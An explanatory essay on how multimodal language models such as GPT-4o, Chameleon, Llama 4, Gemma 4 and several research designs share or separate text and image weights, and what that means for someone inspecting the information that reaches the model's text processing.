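OpenAI trained GPT-4o end to end across text, vision and audio, and says that the same neural network processes all inputs and outputs. Speech no longer has to be converted to text before the model can answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), a safety report, describes rare cases in testing where GPT-4o replied in an imitation of the user's voice. The earlier chain of separate models could hardly have done this, because its speech model received only text. OpenAI responded by training GPT-4o on a few preset voices and adding a separate classifier that ends the conversation if the output voice deviates from them. In internal tests the classifier caught every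 meaningful deviation, and in English about 4% of its alarms were false. This is a good result, but it is a rate measured in tests, whereas the earlier chain's protection was guaranteed by how its parts were connected.

OpenAI also had to train GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices. GPT-4 had not needed this training in the chain because it received no audio of the speaker. The training raised GPT-4o's rate of correct refusals from 83% to 98%.

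OpenAI still runs its text moderation classifier on transcripts of what the user and the model say. But the transcript is now separate from the model's input, so GPT-4o may be responding to something in the audio that the transcript leaves out. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges a similar gap in its own tests. Most of them score only the words of a spoken answer, although the audio can also contain background noise, sound effects or an unexpected voice.

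OpenAI's phrase "the same neural network" doesn't rule out separate encoders in GPT-4o. PaliGemma, which Beyer and colleagues also trained as a whole, has a vision encoder. OpenAI doesn't mention an encoder, a parameter count or a method for turning sound into tokens in the announcement or in the system card's account of data and training. Outsiders also couldn't confirm that one set of weights served every modality. *OmniVox* (2025), a study of emotion recognition, used a separate audio version of GPT-4o because the standard version on OpenAI's developer platform didn't offer sound. This is weak evidence about the architecture, since it may only reflect how OpenAI packaged the product.

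In July 2026 OpenAI partly split its voice system into separate models again. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder questions to another model, initially GPT-5.5. This lets OpenAI replace the second model whenever it has a better one. The programmer Simon Willison had mostly stopped using the previous voice mode because it still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, with knowledge that ended in 2024. OpenAI doesn't describe the form of the messages between the two models. If they are text, an inspector who could read them would again have something like the old transcript, at least for the questions that GPT-Live passes on.

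### Chameleon: pictures as words

Meta published Chameleon's design and released its weights, so describing it takes much less guesswork. Chameleon comes closer to full sharing than any model described so far, and turns pictures into the same kind of tokens as words.

An image tokenizer does the conversion, using a neural network to compute a vector for each region of the picture. It replaces each vector with the nearest one from a fixed list, called a codebook, and that vector's position in the list becomes the token. According to Lin and colleagues, who built on Chameleon, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192. The full vocabulary has 65,536 entries, which leaves 57,344 for everything else, mainly words and pieces of words.

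After that, a picture is part of the token sequence. Image and text tokens pass through the same attention and feed-forward weights. The model's one task is to predict the next token of either kind, so it can produce pictures as well as read them. Meta trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. Lin and colleagues report that it beat Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4V at writing long answers that combine text and images. Meta later released versions with 7 and 34 billion parameters under a research-only licence. These produce only text, which the news roundup *Claude 3.5 Sonnet is powerful, inexpensive, and speedy* describes as a safety measure.

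The backbone has almost no vision-only weights, just the entries for the 8,192 image codes in the table that turns tokens into vectors and in the final matrix that scores the next token.

The tokenizer, however, is a separate vision component. An and colleagues use Chameleon as an example of a design without an independent encoder, but also explain that developers of every type of multimodal model train such tokenizers in advance and freeze them. Changing the codes partway through training would invalidate what the backbone had learned about them. Chameleon's tokenizer receives only the picture, so its output is the same whatever the question. It does much the same job as a vision encoder, but outputs a list of code numbers.

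This makes the interface unusually easy to inspect. Choosing one of 8,192 codes takes 13 bits, so a picture reaches the backbone as

1,024 × 13 = 13,312 bits

or about 1.7 kilobytes. The original pixels take up 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 bytes, roughly 470 times as much. The backbone can't know anything about the picture that isn't in those 1.7 kilobytes. The tokenizer also has a decoder that turns codes back into pixels, which Chameleon needs for producing pictures. With the decoder, an inspector could convert the codes for the bar chart back into an image and look at it. If two bars of different heights now look the same, the difference was probably lost before the backbone. (The decoder can blur details that the codes do contain, so she would want to confirm this with a classifier.) She should also check the edges of the chart. An and colleagues note that Meta crops every picture to a central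 square, which could remove the outer bars of a wide one.

Beyond the interface, an inspector has much less to examine in Chameleon. The model has no added layers that image information must pass through to reach the text, and it trained on both images and text from the first step, so there is no earlier text-only model to compare it with.

### Keeping Chameleon's training stable

Training was unstable with all these weights shared. An and colleagues report that without QK-Norm, one of Meta's fixes, Chameleon diverged after about 20% of its training, meaning its loss stopped improving and rose uncontrollably.

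The two main fixes concern the softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, Z. Attention layers use a softmax to compute attention weights, and the model uses another at the end to turn scores for the next token into probabilities.

Attention can cause problems when its scores grow too large. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If both scores become ten times as large, the weights become 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the token draws almost entirely on one other token. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) links this concentration to diverging losses. QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before the layer compares them, which keeps the scores in a reasonable range.

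At the output, the scores can drift. Adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss gives the model no reason to keep the scores small. Meta therefore added a penalty, known as z-loss:

10⁻⁵ × (log Z)²

With scores of 2 and 1, log Z is about 2.3 and the penalty is about 0.00005. Raising both scores by 100, to 102 and 101, leaves the probabilities unchanged but increases log Z to about 102.3 and the penalty to about 0.1, which is large enough to push the scores back down.

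An and colleagues associate joint training with competition between modalities. One plausible mechanism is that words and image codes have different statistics, and when they share a softmax, training increases each modality's influence by raising its scores. An and colleagues also say that these fixes are "not generic transformer tricks", which seems too strong. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports using the same penalty, z-loss, in a text-only language model, with a coefficient ten times as large. *Purrception* (2025) reports that z-loss stopped an image generator's training from diverging. Models that produce only text or only images can have the same problem, so competition between modalities may have made Chameleon's instability worse without being the sole cause.

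As another precaution, Meta added dropout when fine-tuning the 34-billion-parameter version, which randomly switches off 5% of the model's values at each step. It also warned that when one modality dominates the training data, a model like Chameleon can learn to produce typical outputs regardless of the prompt. The balance matters less in LLaVA because the model never has to predict image tokens.

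### Llama 4: joint training with a vision encoder

Chameleon's developers argued that a model with separate encoders can't learn to reason jointly over images and text, according to the Tom's Guide article *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model*. Less than a year later, Meta used a vision encoder in Llama 4.

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduces two models, Scout and Maverick. Both are mixtures of experts that use 17 billion parameters for each token, out of a total of 109 billion in Scout and 400 billion in Maverick. Meta describes their design as early fusion, meaning that text and image tokens enter one backbone, which it trained on text, images and video together. The training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens.

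Llama 4's vision encoder is based on MetaCLIP, Meta's counterpart to OpenAI's CLIP. Meta trained it alongside a frozen Llama model so that its output would suit a language model. Llama 3 kept this arrangement in its finished design, but in Llama 4 it seems to have been preparation for training the backbone on all types of data together. Meta doesn't say which Llama model it used, how large the encoder is, or whether the encoder's weights changed again during joint training.

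For Llama 3.2 Vision, the news summary *Llama Herd Expands* reports that Meta froze a Llama 3.1 model and added an image encoder, which fits Meta's own description of the experimental versions. On that basis, the two generations compare as follows:

| Part | Llama 3.2 Vision | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Separate network | Separate network |
| Encoder training | Alongside a frozen text model | Alongside a frozen Llama model; any later training undisclosed |
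| Place of the image vectors | Outside the text sequence | In the same sequence as the text |
| Vision-only layers in the backbone | A cross-attention layer after every fourth layer | None described |
| Feed-forward layers of the language model | Text positions only | Text and image tokens |
| Language model's weights | Finished on text, then frozen | Trained on text, images and video together |
| Original text model | Recoverable by leaving out the cross-attention layers | None announced |

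Meta kept a separate image encoder in Llama 4 but gave up most other separation between image and text. Because the model's weights are public, an inspector can test what the encoder passes on, as with LLaVA. But image information no longer enters the text only at added layers that the inspector can monitor. It can reach the text through any attention layer, where attention is divided between the image and the words, so the image's measured contribution again depends on how the inspector removes it.

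Much of Maverick processes both text and image tokens, whichever experts they go to. Every second layer is an ordinary one that all tokens pass through. In the MoE layers between them, each token goes to one of 128 experts and also to an expert that all tokens share. Meta describes no rule that assigns experts by modality, but an inspector can record which of the 128 each token goes to. If image tokens mostly went to a few of them, she would have found weights that specialise in vision.

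Meta also gave up the guarantee that adding vision wouldn't harm performance on text. It says the biggest challenge after pretraining Maverick was balancing input modalities, reasoning and conversation. Meta carefully ordered and mixed the training material, and says the result loses nothing compared with "individual modality expert models", but it publishes no scores for that comparison. The phrase suggests that Meta had trained models specialised in one modality. A text specialist would be a useful control for an inspector, but Meta didn't announce a release of any of these models.

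### Does native training remove separation?

Some press coverage of Llama 4 made stronger claims than Meta had. TechTarget wrote that Meta claims early fusion works "without separate encoders and decoders", then listed the MetaCLIP encoder among the model's features. Capacity Media's *Meet Meta's Llama 4* said the model needs no "external adapters or separate components", then described the encoder a few sentences later. Meta may have encouraged these claims by describing early fusion on its download page, *Llama 4 models*, as "a step change in intelligence from separate, frozen multimodal weights".

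A developer decides when the backbone starts learning from images or sound, and separately decides how much to process those inputs before they reach the backbone. Joint training settles only the first decision. Google trained Gemini 1.0 jointly but fed it features from a speech network. Meta also trained Chameleon and Llama 4 jointly, but passed images through a frozen tokenizer in Chameleon and an encoder in Llama 4. Meta trained the tokenizer and the encoder separately, so joint training ended the separate training of the language model, but not always of the components that process its inputs.

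## 2024 to 2026: separate weights for text and images inside one network

Chameleon's backbone processes text and images with the same weights. Two months after Meta announced it, researchers at the company published a variant that went back to separate weights for text and images, but inside a network trained on both from the start. They wanted to reduce the computing power needed for training.

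Several groups have since tested which weights are worth separating. The best-supported arrangement gives text and images separate feed-forward layers but shared attention. This helps an inspector less than it might seem to, because image information reaches the text through attention.

### MoMa: separate groups of experts

MoMa, which Lin and colleagues built on Chameleon's architecture, replaces the feed-forward layers with mixture-of-experts layers and divides the experts into a text group and an image group. A fixed rule sends each token to the group for its type, and a learned router matches tokens to experts within that group. All tokens share the attention weights. Lin and colleagues split the experts because text and image tokens differ in how much information each one carries and how much they repeat one another.

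To test the idea, they trained models on a trillion tokens and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same training loss as an ordinary model without experts:

| | 4 text and 4 image experts | 8 experts open to every token |
|---|---|---|
| Saving in computation, overall | 3.7 times | 3 times |
| Saving on text | 2.6 times | 3 times |
| Saving on images | 5.2 times | 2.8 times |
| Loss of training speed | 17% | 9% |

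Both versions have eight experts, so the number of experts doesn't explain the difference. The split helped images a great deal and hurt text a little. Text may have done better in the open version because a text token could use any of the eight experts there, but only four in the split one. The split version also ran more slowly. Adjusting for speed narrows the gap, with savings in training time of about 3.1 times for the split version (3.7 × 0.83) and 2.7 times for the open one (3 × 0.91).

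The routers complicate inspection slightly. During training, each expert processes the tokens that score highest for it across a whole batch, so whether it processes a given token can depend on tokens that come later in the text. Those later tokens aren't available when the model generates text one token at a time, so Lin and colleagues afterwards trained a second set of routers that assign each token based on its own vector. To find out which experts handle what in the finished model, an inspector has to record the assignments made by this second set.

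### Mixture-of-Transformers: separate attention weights too

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Transformers*, extended the split to almost every weight in the network. In their design (MoT), text, images and speech each have their own feed-forward layers, normalisation layers and attention matrices. A layer works in three steps:

1. It groups the tokens by modality and computes their queries, keys and values with that modality's matrices.
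2. It puts the tokens back in their original order and computes attention across the whole sequence.
3. It groups them by modality again and applies that modality's output matrix, normalisation and feed-forward layer.

Because of the second step, separate attention weights don't keep information separate. In the worked example of the first section, a text token with the value 1 gave a weight of 0.2 to an image token with the value 5. Suppose that the text matrix now multiplies values by 1 and the image matrix multiplies them by 0.5. The text token's new value is

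0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 5) = 1.3

and 0.5 of that comes from the picture. The image matrix changed how much arrived, but the text weights still receive a mixture.

Each token uses only one set of weights, so MoT needs no more computation per token than an ordinary transformer. A 7-billion-parameter MoT trained the way Chameleon was matched an ordinary model with the same computation per token, using 55.8% of the training computation. The gain was largest for images, where MoT reached the ordinary model's final training loss in 34.8% of the steps. MoT needed 47.2% of the ordinary model's training time to match it on images and 75.6% to match it on text.

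Liang and colleagues chose this design partly because activations for text, images and speech formed distinct clusters inside an ordinary model trained to process all three with the same weights. They projected the activations onto the few directions of greatest variation and saw the clusters in all four layers they plotted, from the first to the thirty-second. Such clusters aren't evidence that the model keeps text and image information separate, though. If the first number in every text vector were near 10 and the first number in every image vector near −10, the clusters would be far apart, but the remaining numbers in a text vector could still be full of information from the image.

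Unlike Chameleon, MoT lets an inspector delete the image weights without changing the model's answers to text-only prompts, because those prompts don't use them. This leaves a working language model, but its weights were trained alongside images, so she can't use it to learn what the model would have been like without them.

She could also run the image weights alone. If the picture comes first in the prompt, they are in effect a vision encoder as deep as the backbone. But the text weights can draw on every layer of that encoder, so there is no single interface to read.

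### LMFusion and BAGEL

Developers can also split the weights of an already trained language model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, lists LMFusion (2024) and BAGEL (2025) among the models built this way.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan et al., 2026), a study from Meta and New York University, notes that LMFusion has separate feed-forward layers for text and images. If a developer freezes every weight that text tokens use, this kind of design provides the same guarantee as Flamingo on prompts without a picture.

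BAGEL has two complete sets of transformer weights, like MoT, but they don't seem to correspond to text and images. The best evidence comes from *MODUS* (Ye, An and colleagues, 2026), which extends BAGEL to 15 modalities, including depth maps and outlines. MODUS converts a picture into two kinds of token. Tokens from a vision encoder capture what the picture shows and go through the same weights as text. Tokens from a separate compression network preserve fine detail and go through the other set of weights, which also generates pictures. MODUS began from BAGEL's trained weights, so BAGEL probably routes its tokens in much the same way.

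An inspector therefore cannot treat the two sets of weights in such a model as one for language and one for vision. If she gave the model the bar chart, the weights that process her question would also process the encoder's representation of the chart. To stop all information about the chart from reaching the text, she would have to block both kinds of image token.

Tong and colleagues tested using one encoder for understanding pictures and another for generating them. This setup did worse than a single encoder on both text and image generation.

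| Design | What is separate | What is shared |
|---|---|---|
| MoMa | Groups of feed-forward experts | Attention weights, and attention across the whole sequence |
| Mixture-of-Transformers | Feed-forward layers, attention matrices and normalisation | Attention across the whole sequence |
| LMFusion | Feed-forward layers | Attention across the whole sequence |
| BAGEL, as extended in MODUS | Two full sets of weights, one of which serves both text and the vision encoder's tokens | Attention across the whole sequence |

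### Fixed splits and learned routing

The designs of 2024 fixed the split between text and images in advance. Tong and colleagues asked whether a model could learn a better split, and trained models from scratch on text, pictures and video. The models predict the next token of text and generate pictures by diffusion, turning random noise into a picture step by step.

Their main measure for text is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 16 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones. Tong and colleagues made one change at a time and kept each one that helped:

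| Model | Text perplexity (lower is better) | Image generation score, DPG (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers shared by text and images | 15.93 | 0.45 |
| Separate feed-forward layers | 15.13 | 0.47 |
| The same, with a better image encoder (SigLIP 2) | 15.06 | 0.57 |
| The same, with learned MoE routing | 12.49 | 0.63 |

Separating the feed-forward layers raised the total number of parameters from 1.5 billion to 2.3 billion. Each token still uses 1.5 billion, so the computation per token stays the same. Only image tokens use the additional 0.8 billion. Text tokens use no more weights than before, so the improvement in text must come from no longer sharing feed-forward weights with images.

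Learned routing brought a much larger improvement, and the MoE model also beat a version of MoT. Tong and colleagues conclude that learned routing is better than a hand-designed split, at least for models trained from scratch. But this improvement is harder to interpret because they matched the models on computation, not total size. Their main MoE configuration has 256 experts per layer and 13.6 billion parameters, about six times as many parameters as the model with separate feed-forward layers.

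In another experiment, Tong and colleagues held the computation per token constant and raised the number of experts from 32 to 1,008, increasing the total from 2.3 billion parameters to 51.5 billion. Perplexity fell steadily. The 32-expert model is the same size as the one with separate feed-forward layers, so comparing them would show what learned routing contributes without additional parameters, but Tong and colleagues instead compared the series with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that has no experts. Some of the drop from 15.06 to 12.49, and probably a good deal of it, therefore comes from total parameter count.

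Size can't be the whole explanation, because in 2024 Liang and colleagues compared MoT with a four-expert MoE that had more parameters, and the MoE did worse, especially on images and speech. The MoEs in the two studies also differed in the number and size of their experts. Tong and colleagues' router picks 16 small experts for each token, and they found that dividing the same computation among more and smaller experts improved both text and images, up to a point. A router with only four large experts has few ways to divide them between modalities. MoMa's results fit this explanation, since eight experts were enough for learned routing to do better on text but not on images.

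### Experts that specialised without a rule

With learned routing, the router learns which experts to use for images instead of following an assignment set in advance. Tong and colleagues examined what the router had learned in a 13.5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. The model reserved some capacity for each modality, but the router could send any token to any of the other experts.

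They passed new text and new pictures through the model and recorded how often each kind of token selected each expert. From these rates they computed a score:

S = (text rate − image rate) / (text rate + image rate)

The score is 1 for an expert that only text tokens select and −1 for one that only image tokens select. If text tokens select an expert 6% of the time and image tokens select it 2% of the time, its score is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. Tong and colleagues call experts that score above 0.5 text experts, those below −0.5 vision experts and the rest multimodal experts.

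The model formed far more text experts than vision experts, even though its training penalized uneven use of experts. Text experts dominated the early layers, while vision and multimodal experts became more common in later ones. Tong and colleagues interpret this as the model processing each modality separately at first and combining them later.

That interpretation goes a little beyond the evidence. The router's choices show which weights process a token, but attention can mix the modalities from the first layer whichever experts the tokens go to. The pictures had also already been through a vision encoder, which may be why the early layers needed so few vision experts. (Brown and colleagues, who put vision-only modules in the early layers, did so in a backbone with no encoder.)

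The router mostly used the same experts for describing pictures and for generating them, though it could have separated the two tasks. Expert use in the two tasks had a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. BAGEL and MODUS, by contrast, use different weights for each task.

An inspector with access to a model's weights, such as Llama 4's, can use this method to map where the model processes image tokens without further help from the developer. The map does not fully separate text from images. At a score of 0.5, the text rate is only three times the image rate, so image tokens can still make up a quarter of a text expert's use if the two kinds are equally common. Text tokens can also carry image information. To show that the vision experts do the visual work, the inspector would have to switch them off and check that the model could no longer read the chart but could still do the same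 arithmetic from a written table.

### Which parts to share

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* contains the most direct test of what to separate. Its models have 1.5 billion parameters before any splitting, and trained on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion of images. Each could split or share three parts: the feed-forward layers, the attention mechanism and the final normalisation. The study compared the results with those of models trained on one modality alone. Negative numbers are improvements:

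| Configuration | Change in text perplexity | Change in image loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward layers split | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feed-forward layers and final normalisation split | Smaller improvement | Smaller improvement |
| Feed-forward layers and attention split | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| All three split | About 0 | About 0 |

Text and images each reduced the model's performance on the other when they shared all weights, but improved it when they had separate feed-forward layers and shared the rest. Separating more of the weights removed most of that benefit, and separating still more removed all of it. The study attributes this to text and images competing for capacity in the feed-forward layers, while shared attention and normalisation allow each to improve performance on the other.

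The test used easy material to make the differences as large as possible. Each image was a single solid colour, and the text consisted of "words" made of one repeated letter. The study seems to have used only one of these simplifications at a time, because the figure of −0.211 also appears in an experiment that paired solid-colour images with ordinary web text. With natural photographs and the same split feed-forward layers, the benefit to text disappeared, and text perplexity was 0.075 worse than in a text-only model. Splitting the layers probably still works better than sharing everything on realistic data, since Tong and colleagues found that advantage with real text and real images.

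The fourth row also doesn't count against MoT, because splitting attention in this experiment stopped text and image tokens from attending to each other at all. MoT splits the attention weights but still lets the tokens attend to each other. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the benefit depended on sharing weights or on exchanging information. The last row was almost bound to be close to zero, because a text network that shares so little with the image network is nearly a text-only model. The study also used a single random seed, so it is hard to tell whether a change as small as 0.045 is meaningful.

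### Separate weights, mixed information

The split that helps leaves attention shared between text and images. Of the four kinds of separation, it provides vision-only weights but doesn't keep text and image information separate. As in the first section's worked example, the text feed-forward layers still process image information, and an inspector couldn't tell from the weights how much.

A model that answers questions about pictures must pass some information between vision and text, but its designers can choose where this happens. Flamingo lets image information enter only through its added layers, and a recent design goes further.

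*MOSAIC* (Chowdhury, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the residual stream by modality. Each modality has its own slice of every vector, with its own attention heads, feed-forward weights and normalisation, none of which can read the other slices. Information crosses between modalities only in cross-attention layers, which alternate with ordinary layers in the later part of the network. An inspector can therefore treat the slices as separate before the first cross-attention layer.

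This makes it easy to remove a modality by setting its slice to zero. Chowdhury and colleagues do this to measure how much each task depends on each modality. They use the Shapley value, which averages a modality's contribution over every order in which the modalities could be added. Suppose a model scores 20 with neither text nor sound, 50 with text alone, 30 with sound alone and 70 with both. Adding text gains 30 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 35. Adding sound gains 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 15. The two values add up to 50, the full model's gain over having neither.

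On a collection of everyday Japanese conversations, MOSAIC scored an average of 7.4 points higher over four tasks than a model that mixes the modalities throughout, with 72% fewer parameters in its backbone. The scores are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts rare and common categories equally. The comparison also includes a new training method that weights each task differently for each modality, so the separation may not explain all of the improvement.

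MOSAIC is far from a commercial assistant, since it sorts conversations into categories and doesn't generate text. After the first cross-attention layer, a modality's slice can also contain information from the others, so zeroing it removes more than that modality's own input. Still, MOSAIC is a counterexample to the idea that strict separation always lowers performance.

### Adding vision late

A developer can also separate text and vision in time by training on text first. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested this with a budget of one trillion tokens, starting the mixed training after 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of text alone. Starting the mixed training later made the model worse at most visual tasks and slightly better at text, though delaying it beyond 600 billion tokens improved text little further.

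This experiment has a serious confound. Half of the mixed stage was image data, so the model that started on images immediately trained on 500 billion image tokens, while the one that started last trained on only 100 billion. Some of the decline must come from having less image training.

A second experiment avoided the problem. It started from text models with different amounts of training and trained each on the same 200 billion tokens of mixed data. The image feed-forward layers began from random values every time. The longer a model had trained on text beforehand, the smaller the outputs of its image feed-forward layers, both in training and in use. The vectors for the markers that open and close an image were also smaller, and text tokens paid less attention to the picture. The study calls this "vision laziness" and suggests that a model with strong language skills learns to guess from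 the words.

Activation sizes are weak evidence for this, because a layer's outputs can be small and still matter a lot. The attention measurements are more direct, but they don't prove that the model ignored the picture either. Training on text first gives inspectors a finished language model for comparison, but if the effect is real, the resulting model may rely less on the pictures they want to study.

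The study then tested its main findings on a larger scale, training models on two trillion tokens. Three of the four were MoE models with 13.5 billion parameters, of which each token uses 1.5 billion:

| Model | Text perplexity | Language accuracy | Visual understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE, pictures from the start | 11.97 | 52.86% | 41.42% |
| The same data and timing, without experts (3.5 billion parameters) | 12.14 | 52.03% | 40.49% |
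| MoE, pictures after 60% of training | 12.25 | 51.78% | 40.66% |
| MoE, pictures from the start, with more text and less image generation | 11.67 | 54.31% | 43.08% |

Comparing the first two rows reveals little about the effect of separating modalities, because the MoE model has almost four times as many parameters in total but uses fewer than half as many for each token. Using experts improved visual understanding by 0.93 points, less than the 1.66 points gained by changing the MoE model's data to raise the share of text from 50% to 70% and cut image generation from 25% to 5%.

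The comparison of timing is better controlled, because the late model was trained on as many image tokens as the early one, all in the last 40% of its training. It scored only 0.76 points lower on visual understanding and 1.08 points lower on language accuracy. On these figures, a developer who trained in this order would lose about a point on each measure, but could save a copy of the model just before image training began. That copy would be the text-only version an inspector needs for comparison.

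## 2026: labs keep, retrain or remove the vision encoder

By 2026 developers largely agreed on training the backbone on text and images together, but they disagreed on how to process images before they reach the backbone. Google froze the vision encoder in four sizes of its Gemma 4 family and left it out of the fifth. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati and others founded in 2025, built its models without a vision encoder. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, trained a new encoder from random weights alongside its backbone. Meta released a model with a frozen encoder nearly four times as large as Google's largest.

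### Gemma 4: two designs in one family

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five open-weight models, named E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B-A4B and 31B after their approximate parameter counts in billions. The 26B-A4B model is a mixture of experts that uses 3.8 billion parameters for each token. E2B and E4B have 2.3 and 4.5 billion parameters, not counting some large lookup tables. Their vision encoder has 150 million parameters in 16 layers, while the one in 26B-A4B and 31B has 550 million in 27 layers. Google kept both encoders frozen during pre-training.

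The encoder cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes attention between all the patches. It then pools the results in three-by-three blocks, so the backbone gets one token for each square of 48 by 48 pixels. The user can cap the number of tokens at 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120. At the highest setting, the encoder processes up to 1,120 × 9 = 10,080 patches.

In Flamingo and the experimental Llama 3-V, freezing kept the original language model recoverable. Here, Google froze the encoder but trained the backbone on web pages, code and images, so removing the encoder from the 31B leaves a language model that has already learned from images. Joint training did not change the encoder itself. If the 26B-A4B and the 31B have identical encoder weights, which the inspector can check by comparing the files, a classifier that recovers bar heights from one encoder's output will also work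 on the other's.

Gemma 4 12B has no encoder for images or sound. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* says that separate encoders add latency and memory use, and that the backbone does the visual processing instead. Google DeepMind adds that developers can fine-tune the entire model in one pass.

### What enters the 12B

The 12B also takes in squares of 48 by 48 pixels, with three colour values per pixel:

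48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 numbers

One matrix turns these into a vector of the backbone's length. That length follows from the size of the table that turns text tokens into vectors. The table has about 1,000 million weights for 262,000 vocabulary entries, or roughly 3,800 per entry, which fits a length of 3,840. The matrix then needs

6,912 × 3,840 = 26,542,080 weights

or about 26.5 million. Google's report gives 35 million for what it calls a single large matrix multiplication, so about 8.5 million are unaccounted for. The position information probably explains the gap. Google's launch post lists a positional embedding next to the matrix, and the report describes it as based on two-dimensional coordinates. Suppose that the model stores one vector for every possible row and one for every possible column. A very long, thin picture could have 1,120 tokens in a single line, so each table would need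 1,120 entries:

2 × 1,120 × 3,840 = 8,601,600

That brings the total to 35.1 million, which is close to the reported figure, but this breakdown is a reconstruction and not Google's own. On either figure, the input stage is less than a fifteenth the size of the encoder it replaced.

Audio processing is even simpler. The software cuts the recording into 40-millisecond chunks, each containing 640 numbers at 16,000 samples a second. A 640 × 3,840 matrix, with about 2.5 million weights, replaces the 305-million-parameter audio encoder used in E2B and E4B.

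An inspector can work out exactly what this kind of interface discards. The matrix reduces 6,912 numbers to 3,840, so there are at least 3,072 independent ways to alter the square without changing the matrix's output. She can compute them from the public weights and check whether the output still distinguishes a tall bar from a slightly shorter one, though the normalisation steps around the matrix complicate the calculation a little. With the 31B, she would have to rely on a trained classifier, whose failures are harder to interpret.

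The exact answer covers only a small question, because the model reads the chart in its backbone. Researchers have started to trace which of the 12B model's layers do this, but they have no separate component to examine.

### Comparing scores within the family

The family looks like a natural experiment, with the same developer and the same generation of models, and an encoder missing from only one of them. These are some of the report's scores:

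| | 31B | 26B-A4B | 12B | E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 550M | 550M | None | 150M |
| MMLU Pro (text only) | 85.2 | 82.6 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| MMMU Pro (college-level questions with images) | 76.9 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 52.6 |
| InfographicVQA, up to 1,120 image tokens | 92.0 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 70.0 |
| InfographicVQA, up to 280 image tokens | 82.8 | 77.8 | 58.7 | 54.8 |
| OmniDocBench error, up to 1,120 image tokens (lower is better) | 0.131 | 0.149 | 0.164 | 0.181 |
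| OmniDocBench error, up to 280 image tokens | 0.201 | 0.269 | 0.408 | 0.307 |

The 12B scored 4.7 points below the 26B-A4B on MMMU Pro. It also scored 5.4 points lower on MMLU Pro, which has no pictures, so a weaker language model could explain the whole gap. Other differences also complicate the comparison. The 12B has less than half as many total parameters but uses about three times as many per token. It has 48 layers against 30, and Google also trained it on sound, unlike the two larger models. The report doesn't give the amount of training data for any of them, and there is no 12B with an encoder to compare against.

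Changing the resolution gives a better comparison, because each model is compared with itself. When Google cut the maximum number of image tokens from 1,120 to 280, the four sizes with an encoder lost between 9.2 and 19.3 points on InfographicVQA, which asks about posters full of small text and figures, while the 12B lost 29.7. On OmniDocBench, which tests document transcription, the error grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in the models with an encoder and by 2.5 in the 12B. At the lower setting, the 12B transcribed documents worse than E4B, whose backbone is less than half the size of the 12B's.

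A plausible reason is that the picture now has a quarter as many pixels, so each 48-pixel square covers four times as much of the page and may contain several words. The encoder splits such a square into nine patches and processes them through 16 or 27 layers before merging them, while the 12B converts the whole square into one vector in a single step. On MMMU Pro, where fine print matters less, the 12B lost only 1.4 points and the 31B lost 1.1.

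This is still weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the 12B may have trained on fewer low-resolution pictures. Brown and colleagues varied the encoder while keeping the backbone the same, and studies of that kind are a better way to measure what a model loses without an encoder.

The 12B did slightly better than E4B at translating speech into English from four of six languages and trailed by at most 0.2 points on the other two. Google takes this as proof that a model can perform competitively without an audio encoder. That seems fair, although the 12B needed a much larger backbone to achieve these scores.

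### Thinking Machines: a small input stage and one decoder

Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on May 11, describes a model for live conversation. The model has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them at a time. It takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text, produces 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats. All the inputs and outputs are in one sequence of tokens.

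The company calls the design "encoder-free early fusion". The model cuts each video frame into patches of 40 by 40 pixels, or 4,800 numbers per patch, and passes each patch through a small network called an hMLP. The company trained this network, the sound input, the sound output and the transformer together from scratch.

With LLaVA, an inspector had a simple way to keep the text from affecting the image activations, which was to put the image first in the prompt. She often can't do this in a live conversation, because a frame may arrive after the user has spoken, and its activations may then depend on what the user said. She could still replay the video without the speech and compare the two runs.

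Like OpenAI's GPT-Live, the interaction model hands harder tasks to a second model that works in the background. It sends the full conversation rather than a single question. If these messages are text, an inspector could use them as a partial transcript, as with GPT-Live. The inspector would need access to the system, which VentureBeat noted was not available to the public or businesses at the time of the announcement.

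Inkling, which the company released on July 15, is far more open, and anyone can download its weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes a 66-layer mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters; it uses 41 billion of them for each token. The model accepts text, images and sound and produces text.

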